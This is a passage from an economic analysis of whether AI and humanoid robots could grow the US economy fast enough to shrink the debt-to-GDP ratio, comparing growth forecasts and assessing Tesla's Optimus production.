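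Swagel's estimate holds up well. With the final results for fiscal 2026, the equation gives a break-even growth rate of 7.1 percent if the interest rate is 4 percent, and 8.1 percent if it is 5 percent. Those interest rates are close to what the Treasury pays on new bonds, but the average on all its debt is still 3.4 percent. Swagel's figure will therefore apply once the government has refinanced most of its debt at today's yields. The break-even rate of 6.1 percent is a better estimate for the next year or two.

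Bessent's 3 percent real growth is too low to stop the debt ratio rising unless something else improves. With 2 percent inflation, nominal growth would be about 5.1 percent, and the ratio would still rise by about a point a year. Growth at that rate would be enough if the primary deficit fell to 1.6 percent of GDP. The White House assumed improvements of this kind in its September 2025 projections, which the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget compares with CBO's. In the White House projections, real growth is about 3 percent and the debt ratio falls to 92 percent in 2035. The deficit also shrinks from 7.0 percent of GDP in 2026 to 1.9 percent in 2035, and the yield on 10-year Treasury notes falls to 3.3 percent. Faster growth would explain some of the smaller deficit by raising tax revenue. However, the 10-year yield has since risen above 5 percent.

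The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates break-even real growth at 3.5 to 4 percent over a decade, according to the same Fortune report on Swagel. This is lower than Swagel's estimate, probably because the model uses lower interest rates or because growth reduces the primary deficit in the model. Kent Smetters, who directs the model, nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that growing out of the debt is "pretty clearly" not feasible. He thinks people have the causality backwards, and that dealing with the debt is a way to help growth.

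This is a good objection to Bessent but a weak one to Musk. The Senate Budget Committee Democrats cite a CBO estimate that stabilizing the debt would make the economy 1.4 percent larger after 30 years. Musk expects several times that much extra growth in a single year, which would make the effect of debt on growth too small to matter. If he is wrong about AI, his argument fails regardless of how debt affects growth.

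### Growth has to last

Faster growth holds the debt ratio down only while it lasts. Suppose AI made GDP 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and growth then went back to 1.8 percent. The ratio would drop from 101 to 92 percent. With the same interest rate and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, the ratio would be back at 101 percent in a little over four years.

The Center for American Progress illustrates the difference between higher productivity and faster productivity growth with a factory where five people make ten widgets. AI lets them make fifteen, so productivity rises by half. If they keep making fifteen every year, they are permanently more productive, but their productivity growth has returned to zero. The internet had a similar effect on the American economy. Productivity growth rose during the 1990s, peaked around 2000 and then fell back to its earlier rate,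 although people kept using the internet.

Musk's argument therefore depends on AI and robots continuing to improve or multiply for many years. He expects this, but it is a much stronger assumption than assuming a single large gain in efficiency.

### Double-digit growth

Musk's prediction to Patel was double-digit growth. If real growth is 10 percent and inflation 2 percent, nominal GDP grows by 12.2 percent a year. Starting from a debt ratio of 101 percent, with an interest rate of 3.4 percent and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, the ratio after one year is

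1.01 × 1.034 / 1.122 + 0.026 = 0.957,

or about 96 percent. That is a fall of five points in a year, without any tax increase or spending cut. Repeating the calculation for later years, and for slower growth, gives the following debt ratios:

| Real growth (%) | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 17 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 103 | 122 | 137 |
| 3 | 102 | 110 | 116 |
| 4 | 101 | 101 | 102 |
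| 5 | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| 10 | 96 | 63 | 50 |

With real growth of 1.8 percent a year, the simple equation puts the debt-to-GDP ratio after ten years within two points of CBO's projection of 120 percent for 2036, which suggests that the equation is adequate for this purpose. With 10 percent growth, the ratio halves in about 17 years. The arithmetic supports Musk if growth is that fast, and the ratio would still fall if growth were only 5 percent.

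If Musk meant 10 percent nominal growth, the debt ratio would fall much more slowly, by 3.5 percentage points in the first year, and would take about 34 years to halve.

Even 10 percent real growth would not pay off the debt. After 17 years, the government would owe over $110 trillion, about three and a half times as much as now, in an economy seven times as large before adjusting for inflation. Debt would keep falling as a share of GDP, but more and more slowly, and would level off at 33 percent, where new borrowing raises the share each year by as much as growth lowers it. To go below that, the government would have to shrink its primary deficit, and to reach zero it would have to run a surplus. The outcome Musk told Rogan he wanted therefore depends on Congress or a large rise in revenue, whatever the growth rate.

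All of these results hold the interest rate, inflation and the primary deficit's share of GDP fixed while growth rises more than fivefold, but all three would probably change. Faster growth brings in more tax, which would help, but it can also raise interest rates, and Musk expects AI to make prices fall.

Even with 10 percent real growth, the equation implies that the debt ratio would not fall initially if the average interest rate reached 9.3 percent, the primary deficit tripled to 7.9 percent of GDP, or prices fell by 3.5 percent a year, with the other inputs unchanged in each case. CBO projects nothing close to the first two, but falling prices are a bigger problem for Musk's argument because he forecasts them himself. Smaller changes in all three at once could have the same effect. With 5 percent real growth, an average interest rate of only 4.4 percent would be enough on its own to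 stop the ratio falling.

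## How much growth AI is expected to bring

Most published forecasts project that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to American growth. Growth would have to be about two points higher than CBO projects to stop the debt from rising as a share of GDP, and about eight points higher to reach the double-digit rates Musk describes. A few models produce such rates, but they assume that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies did or take over the work of improving itself.

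CBO's forecast is one of the lowest. Its baseline assumes that AI will raise annual total factor productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). This would make the economy 1 percent larger in 2036 than it would be without AI (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). CBO sees the gain as partly offsetting a shortage of workers. It now expects the population to grow by only 0.3 percent a year, half the rate it projected a year earlier.

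The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reaches a similar figure. It estimates which tasks generative AI can do and assumes that firms will adopt it about as quickly as they adopted comparable technologies. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and nearly 3 percent by 2055, or about 0.15 points a year for the first decade and less after that. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT whose method Penn Wharton adapted, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 points a year to TFP growth.

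Other institutions expect more. Cunningham (2025), who compiled the main forecasts, lists an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years, and a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 points a year, also over ten years. Goldman's ten-year period begins only once AI is in wide use.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of expert opinion. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public (counts from Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, which is more than most official forecasts but barely above the average for 2021 to 2025.

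The same number has a different meaning in the survey, where economists expected labor productivity to grow by 2.0 percent a year around 2030, and by 2.5 percent only if AI makes "moderate" progress. The Budget Lab at Yale used the 2.5 percent figure when it modeled AI's effect on the debt, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*. That figure is a conditional forecast, not what economists expect overall.

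The Trump administration assumes GDP will grow 3.0 percent a year, while CBO assumes 1.8 percent, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. AI seems to be a large part of the administration's reasoning. An economist in the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) calculates that GDP would grow about 3 percent a year if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.7 percent. That 0.9-point increase is nine times what CBO includes for AI in its projections.

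The highest figures from a formal model come from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a "modest", a "substantial" and an "extreme" path to the start of 2030. In the extreme one, GDP reaches $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. The researchers say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. Anthropic has an interest in people believing that AI is powerful, though it also published some outside reviewers' complaint that the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment.

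The table gives every forecast as total real GDP growth so that the figures can be compared. Where a forecaster gives only AI's contribution, the table adds it to 1.7 percent, CBO's projection without its allowance for AI. It treats each added point of TFP or labor productivity growth as an added point of GDP growth, which is a fair approximation. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points a year of TFP growth in the business sector would raise GDP by about 5 percent after a decade.

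| Forecast | Published | Method | Period | Real GDP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | Productivity trend plus an allowance for AI | 2027–2036 | 1.8 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Tasks AI can do, times cost savings | Ten years | 1.8 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | Acemoglu's method with past adoption rates | To 2035 | 1.8 |
| OECD | June 2025 | Tasks AI can do | Ten years | 2.1–3.0 |
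| Karger and colleagues, economists | March 2026 | Survey | 2025–2029 | 2.5 |
| Trump administration | 2026 | Budget assumption | Ten years | 3.0 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Tasks AI can do | Ten years after wide adoption | 3.2 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, if AI progress is rapid | March 2026 | Survey | 2045–2049 | 3.5 |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | March 2026 | Survey | 2045–2049 | 5.3 |
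| Korinek and colleagues, modest | September 2026 | Model with assumed AI progress | Year to January 2030 | 2.4 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | September 2026 | Same model | Year to January 2030 | 5.4 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | September 2026 | Same model | Year to January 2030 | 15.4 |
| Musk | February 2026 | None given | Within a matter of years | 10 or more |

Only four rows show growth above the roughly 4 percent that would stop the debt ratio from rising. Three of them are conditional on AI progress that the sources do not predict. The fourth, Musk's, is an unconditional forecast.

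### Why the forecasts differ

Many of these forecasts multiply the same few numbers:

gain in productivity = share of work AI can do × share of that work where firms use it × saving in cost.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66 percent over a decade. He took from earlier research that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He put the saving in labor costs at 27 percent, which is about 14.4 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives the 0.66 percent gain.

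Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, and AI has improved a great deal since then. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps his estimate that 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, but projects how much faster people will work as models improve. It projects that productivity will rise 20 percent over ten years, about 30 times Acemoglu's figure. Unlike Acemoglu, it doesn't consider whether using AI is profitable, and this alone multiplies the result by more than four. Most of the remaining difference comes from replacing his 27 percent cost saving with a 175 percent productivity increase.

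The second substitution exaggerates the gain. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast still needs 36 percent of the original time, so the saving is 64 percent. With that figure, the formula gives about 7 percent over the decade, or 0.7 percentage points a year. This is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate, and it would put growth at about 2.4 percent, close to what the surveyed economists expect.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios vary the same inputs. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and makes them about 35 percent more productive. In the substantial scenario, it affects 12 percent of tasks, with a gain of 57 percent. In the extreme scenario, it affects 30 percent of tasks, with a gain of over 120 percent. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI does nine-tenths of that work without a person and that no new tasks appear for people to do.

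Only about half of the extreme scenario's growth comes from total factor productivity (TFP). Most of the rest comes from investment, which leaves the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The researchers acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, but they argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. If power plants or chip factories took longer to build, growth would be slower even with equally capable AI.

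Economists disagree about which of these inputs matters most. Cunningham argues that growth forecasts differ mainly because people expect different progress in AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking forecasters to predict growth under the same three descriptions of AI in 2030. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth remained, so it must come from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy.

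Their "rapid" scenario is close to what Musk expects. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. These systems are also as cheap and reliable as people. Even in this scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. On average, the economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance.

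The economists expected so little growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption could explain low growth in the 2020s, but it is less convincing for the late 2040s, when machines that match people on cost and quality would have been available for 15 years or more. The economists were also unsure, and their combined forecasts for that period gave a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent.

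### The case for explosive growth

Economists use the term "explosive growth" for rates far above anything in recent history, often 20 or 30 percent a year. The argument for it starts from the idea that the number of people limits growth today. Companies can invest in more machines, but not in more workers to run them or more researchers to improve them. If the number of workers stays the same, each additional machine adds less output.

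If AI and robots could do all the work, that limit would disappear. Suppose $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, and their owners reinvest 20 percent of it. Reinvestment then adds 6.7 percent a year to the stock of machines. If 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 1.7 percent. Now suppose a better AI model doubles what each machine produces. The same reinvestment rate then adds 13.3 percent a year to the stock, and the economy grows by 8.3 percent. If the owners also reinvested half of the output, the economy would grow by 28 percent a year.

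Doubling productivity raises the growth rate and keeps it higher in an economy where machines build machines, rather than producing only the one-time gain it gives in an economy that depends on human workers. This faster growth could last long enough to hold the debt ratio down.

Research could add a second loop, in which better ideas raise output and the extra output pays for more research. New ideas get harder to find, and Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep total factor productivity growing by 1 percent. That is difficult when people do the research and the population barely grows. If AI does the research, the effort can grow as fast as the economy can build computers. In the simple machine economy above, growth would then keep accelerating even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

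There is a rough historical precedent. For most of human history, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas about how to grow food. The economist Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that world population growth had sped up over many thousands of years in roughly the way this loop predicts. The loop broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. AI would restore it, because companies would spend extra income on more machines that can think.

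Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed these arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and, as Karger and colleagues report, gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100, provided someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. They thought regulation, physical limits or the difficulty of making AI do what people want could prevent it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a far bolder forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of 30 percent growth or more by the end of this decade. It also lists a model of fully automated work in which the economy settles at 18 percent growth a year.

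Musk's forecast needs something like the machine loop, because he is counting on robots to do the physical work. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth without it. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by less than 1 percent by 2030. The growth comes from automating office work very quickly, so it may not continue once most office work is automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in October that such growth would need a steady supply of new industries and inventions, according to *马斯克：美债问题只能靠AI和机器人解决* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 财联社.

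### The case that the slowest tasks set the pace

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that most products need many kinds of work, and speeding up one kind does little to speed up the others. An architect who designs a house in a minute still has to wait for the permit, the concrete and the roofers. As design gets cheaper, it also becomes a smaller part of the cost of a house, so further improvements in design matter less. The same happened in farming, whose productivity rose so much that it now accounts for only about 1 percent of the American economy.

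How much this matters depends on how easily the economy can substitute one kind of work for another. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks mostly complement each other, and set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5. At an elasticity of zero, the economy would need every kind of work in fixed proportions. Suppose AI did a share *s* of all work instantly and for free, and the people who had done it moved to the remaining tasks. If capital were not a limit, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*)² with an elasticity of 0.5, and by 1/(1 − *s*) with an elasticity of zero.

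| Share of work that AI does for free | Output with elasticity of 0.5 | Output with fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

Even infinitely fast AI therefore raises output by a limited amount as long as people have to do some of the work. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, argues in recent work with Christopher Tonetti that the elasticity is lower than 0.5, which would bring the results closer to the right-hand column. Research has bottlenecks too. An AI model can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but clinical trials still take years. This is why the effect on new ideas is so small in the Anthropic model.

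As Dynan and colleagues note, Jones showed in 2026 that American output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time. One explanation is that each new technology sustained growth as the gains from earlier ones ran out. AI could do the same, in which case it would keep growth near 2 percent rather than raise it.

The bottleneck limits how much output can rise, but not how fast. If AI took over half of all work within ten years, a fourfold increase in output would add about 15 percent a year to growth. Spread over 40 years, the same increase would add about 3.5 percent a year. Musk could therefore be right about double-digit growth for a time even if Jones is right about bottlenecks, provided companies automated work very quickly.

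The potential gains are already huge at 90 percent automation, and the formula's upper limit also disappears if machines can do everything. We can't tell from history whether that would happen, because every earlier technology still needed people to operate and improve it. Jones himself has worked on models in which full automation makes growth accelerate without limit, and Korinek co-wrote another such model, from 2026. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about how much work will remain for people.

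Acemoglu's low estimate is easier to challenge, because it depends on which tasks AI could do profitably a few years ago. His formula also keeps the list of tasks fixed, so it leaves out products that don't exist yet. But his point about profitability still holds, because a company gains nothing from using AI for a task if checking the results costs too much.

How quickly AI can raise growth is the most important open question for Musk's argument. Permits, construction and people's reluctance to change how they work will probably keep growth well below 10 percent in the next few years, but they are a weaker reason to rule out 10 percent growth in the 2040s.

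### What the productivity figures show

There is no clear sign of AI in the national productivity figures so far. In February 2026, Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that a "liftoff" had begun, with productivity growth doubling in 2025, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Economist disagreed in an article reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, which estimated 2025 growth at about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average of about 2 percent.

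Later data show faster growth in labor productivity, but little sign that technology caused it. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of TFP, which also adjusts for how hard existing staff and machines are worked, rose by only 0.07 percent over the same period. A single year of this measure is unreliable, but it does not support the idea of a boom.

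Brynjolfsson explains the delay with a "J-curve". Companies that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on training people and reorganizing work. The statistics count most of that as a cost, so measured productivity stalls or dips before it rises. GDP may also miss some gains. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, cited in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), argue that the national accounts may undercount improvements in quality. Uncounted gains may make people better off, but they bring in little tax revenue, because the Treasury taxes incomes and profits measured in dollars.

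AI has affected GDP more visibly through data center construction. In October 2025, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. He added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have replaced about half of that growth (Fortune, 2025).

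The net contribution to growth is smaller than such investment figures suggest, because much of the hardware is imported and its production counts toward another country's GDP. Construction also adds to growth only while spending keeps rising, so the data centers will have to make other businesses more productive to help with the debt. It is too early to tell reliably whether they are doing so.

Studies of individual tasks show much larger gains. Korinek and colleagues assume, based on field trials and evidence from leading firms, that in mid-2026 AI made people 35 to 57 percent more productive at the tasks they used it for. An earlier estimate based on conversations with Claude implied that AI made people about five times as productive, but the researchers start from the lower figures.

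Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in June that such gains do not automatically become measurable productivity, because adoption is uneven and companies have to make other investments first. Bottlenecks in other tasks may also limit the gains. If a programmer writes code twice as fast, someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

### Why output lags behind capability

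AI has improved much faster than measured productivity. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but took up to three days on some of them. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five within the contestants' time limit, a gold-medal score. Models have kept improving since.

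None of this raises GDP until people put it to work, as Korinek pointed out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), a major technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and only after that do national productivity figures improve.

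AI adoption is still at an early stage. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the economy's work, but people used it for only about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Even if it made that work 50 percent more productive, GDP would rise by less than half a percent, which is hard to detect in national statistics. The estimate is deliberately cautious, but it would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion.

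AI models improved enormously in a single year while total factor productivity barely moved, which is good evidence that better models don't quickly and automatically produce growth. The lag is much weaker evidence about how large the gains will eventually be, because the early figures would look the same whether AI was going to transform the economy or do very little. For the same reason, supporters of the J-curve can't cite the weak figures as proof that a boom is coming.

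The surveyed economists expect generative AI to assist with about 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, or 24 percent if AI progress is rapid. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI would have to affect 30 percent of all work by the start of 2030, more than 20 times the company's estimate for mid-2026. Companies would have to change how they work at an unprecedented pace, although falling prices and AI systems that can work alone for long periods make the scenario less far-fetched than it was a year ago.

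Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But in the Anthropic model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth next year would rule out very little. The year 2028 would be a better test, because in the extreme scenario the economy is about 16 percent larger by the end of that year than it would have been without AI. Musk also told Kamath that output would start to outgrow the money supply around then. If growth in 2028 is still 2 or 3 percent, his timetable will have been wrong, even if much faster growth comes later.

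## What humanoid robots would have to add

Software can't pour concrete or turn a patient in bed, so Musk pairs AI with robots. He told Patel that before robots arrive, AI can at most do what a person at a computer does, which he described as "moving electrons" and making people more productive. He put customer service alone at close to a trillion dollars a year worldwide, and said he would be surprised if AI could not do everything a person does at a computer by the end of 2026. But if AI speeds up only office work, physical work will limit how fast the economy can grow, and robots are Musk's answer to that argument.

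### The robot growth loop

Musk calls Optimus "the infinite money glitch", after video game bugs that let players make unlimited money. He gave two reasons in Patel's interview. First, he said, a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of its intelligence, its dexterity and the power of its chips, all of which are improving exponentially. If each doubled, the robot would be eight times as useful. Second, robots can build more robots, so their number would also multiply.

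Collison objected that labor is only one input, and that land or copper might run out. Musk conceded that the glitch is "not infinite" but said the limits are very far off, since capturing a millionth of the sun's energy would support an economy roughly 100,000 times the size of today's. But the debt depends on how fast the economy grows over the next few decades, not on how large it could eventually become, and a new copper mine takes many years to open.

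Patel saw the plan as circular, because building a million robots takes the kind of manufacturing workforce that America lacks and that the robots are meant to provide. Musk replied that "you can close that recursive loop pretty quickly", even with a small number of robots.

Musk's own cost estimate gives a rough sense of how fast robots could build more robots. He told the investor Ron Baron, according to a transcript by The Singju Post, that labor and materials for each Optimus would cost $20,000 to $30,000 about a year after production reaches a million a year. Suppose the cost is $25,000 and all of it ultimately pays for human work at $40 an hour, from the mine to final assembly. Each robot then takes about 625 hours of human work to make. A robot that runs 5,400 hours a year at half a person's speed does 2,700 hours' worth of human work, enough to build four more. If robots could do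 all the work of making robots, their number would grow more than fivefold every year.

The result is very different if robots can do only some of the work. When Patel asked how much of the human work in a Tesla factory the current Optimus could do, Musk guessed 10 to 20 percent, "maybe more". At 15 percent, people would still have to do the other 85 percent, so the same staff could build only about 18 percent more robots, no matter how many robots with the same skills were added. At 90 percent, the same staff could build ten times as many. The loop closes only when robots can do nearly every job in the supply chain, including mining, refining and repairing the machines.

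### How many robots add one percent to GDP

Even without the loop, robots would add to the economy by working. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so one percent of it is 1.7 million workers. The number of robots needed to raise GDP by one percent is

robots = 1.7 million / (*h* × *q* × *a*),

where *h* is a robot's working hours relative to a person's, *q* is its output per hour relative to the average worker's, and *a* is the percentage by which GDP rises when the amount of labor rises by one percent.

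A full-time worker puts in about 1,800 hours a year. Musk expects the best early use of robots to be jobs that run around the clock, so the base case assumes that a robot works 5,400 hours, three times as many, which leaves more than a third of the year for charging and repairs. It also assumes that a robot produces half as much per hour as the average worker, and that companies add enough buildings and equipment for the robots to be as well supplied as people are, which makes *a* equal to 1. The result is 1.7 million / (3 × 0.5 × 1), or about 1.13 million robots.

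| Assumptions | Robots needed | Time for a line making a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.1 million | 14 months |
| Robot as productive per hour as the average worker | 0.6 million | 7 months |
| Robot a quarter as productive per hour | 2.3 million | 2 years 3 months |
| Robot works only 1,800 hours a year | 3.4 million | 3 years 5 months |
| No extra buildings or other equipment (*a* = 0.6) | 1.9 million | 1 year 11 months |
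| A quarter as productive, 1,800 hours and no extra equipment | 11.3 million | Never, if robots last five years |

The value of 0.6 in the last two rows is roughly labor's share of national income, which economists commonly use to estimate how much additional workers produce when nothing else changes. Assuming that a robot produces half as much as the average worker is also more demanding than it looks, because factory and warehouse jobs pay around 30 percent less than the average job. A robot as good as a warehouse worker would count as about 0.7 of an average worker, and one half as good would count as about 0.35.

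Every row assumes that anyone a robot replaces finds equally productive work elsewhere. If robots took over existing jobs and the workers stayed at home, GDP would barely rise.

Durability matters as much as speed. If robots last five years, a line making a million a year can sustain at most five million, because after that its whole output replaces worn-out machines. In the base case, five million robots do the work of 7.5 million people and raise GDP by 4.4 percent in total. Growth would be about 0.9 percentage points higher for five years and then return to its old rate. That increase is less than half of the two extra points needed to stop the debt rising as a share of GDP. If the robots wore out after a year, the total gain in GDP would be only 0.9 percent.

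Double-digit growth needs about eight extra percentage points, or some nine million additional robots in the first year. Tesla is building a second plant in Austin for the next version of its robot, Optimus 4, with a target of 10 million a year, according to Statementdog's transcript of its July earnings call, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Musk's production targets are therefore large enough to matter, if the robots are as capable as the base case assumes. But the Austin plant would also reach a ceiling of 50 million robots after five years. Growth could continue at that pace only if Tesla or others kept building factories faster and faster, which would require the loop.

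### Where production stands

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a very useful Optimus robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) notes that the line in Fremont, California, is designed to make up to a million robots a year in the long run, and that Musk didn't promise to reach that rate in 2027. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, deliveries to other companies should begin around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs.

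Actual output is far lower. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week in September. That was roughly ten times as many as a few months earlier, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Even 500 a week would be 26,000 a year, less than 3 percent of what the line is designed for. In the base case, a year's output at that rate would do the work of 39,000 people, or 0.02 percent of the labor force. Schurman (2026) reports in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* that Tesla's next target is 1,000 a week. The line's full rate is about 20,000 a week.

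Many of the early robots won't do paid work. Tesla collects driving data from millions of owners' cars, but as Patel pointed out to Musk, no such fleet exists for robots. Tesla therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 500 a week, building them would take five to nine months.

Tesla has roughly kept to Musk's schedule for its robot factory, but not for the number of useful robots. Musk once predicted 5,000 robots in 2025, which Tesla probably missed, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, a copy of a report by The Verge. In January 2025 he told investors that things would "go ballistic next year", as Steiner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*. That October he planned a million-unit production line by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings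 Call* (2025). Tesla removed its Model S and Model X lines at Fremont and started production there before the end of 2026, with most of the new equipment installed by October.

On the October 2026 earnings call, Musk said that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) adds that he told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, and that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus. The December forecast repeated October's date, and Tesla's latest quarterly report still shows a dash for Optimus's production capacity (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

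If the line reached full speed at the start of 2028, about as early as Musk's statements allow, Tesla would not have built enough robots to add one percent to GDP until early 2029 in the base case. That is later than the date he gave Kamath, roughly the end of 2028. Software could still produce rapid growth by then, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but robots are very unlikely to contribute much to it.

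### The hand, the brain and the factory

Musk told Patel that humanoid robots have only three hard problems: the hand, real-world intelligence and manufacturing at scale. Ten months later Tesla was still struggling with all of them.

Musk considers the hand a harder problem than the rest of the robot's hardware combined. The hand and forearm contain 50 actuators, each a small motor with its own gears and electronics. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin they don't heal. Another unsolved problem Musk lists is making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If robots lasted only a month, a production line making a million a year would keep only about 83,000 running.

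The robot's intelligence is harder for outsiders to judge. The September report said that Optimus could not generalize, meaning it couldn't apply what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks. In October, Musk said Tesla was still working on the design of the AI, and he promised that within a month or two there would be a video of the robot doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. The growth loop depends most on the ability to generalize, because a robot that needs months of training for each new job will spread through the economy slowly.

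Manufacturing is difficult because Tesla can't order most of the parts from existing suppliers, as it can wheels and mirrors for a new car. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Tesla has had to design almost all of them. Musk expects output to follow an S-curve, very slow at first, then rapid, then level. At the December meeting he called production 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype, according to 量子位's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. The world now makes about a sixth of that number each year, enough for roughly 170,000 robots. When asked about the gears, Musk said Tesla was inventing new ways to make them, but he named no suppliers.

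Other companies' humanoids are starting to do some factory work. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that leading Chinese makers have put them on trial factory lines. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, some sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt. Whether such robots are good enough for regular production depends on how often they fail and how much each failure disrupts the work. A robot that handled one part a minute and got 95 percent of them right would fail three times an hour. If a person needed two minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after about ten robots, which would save a great deal of labor. But if each failure stopped the assembly line, the robot would be useless there. The trial lines suggest that manufacturers expect robots to do simple, repetitive jobs before long, but they are much weaker evidence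 that robots could soon run a whole factory.

### If China builds the robots

Most humanoid robots come from China. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, estimates that companies shipped more than 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped 85 percent of the third-quarter total.

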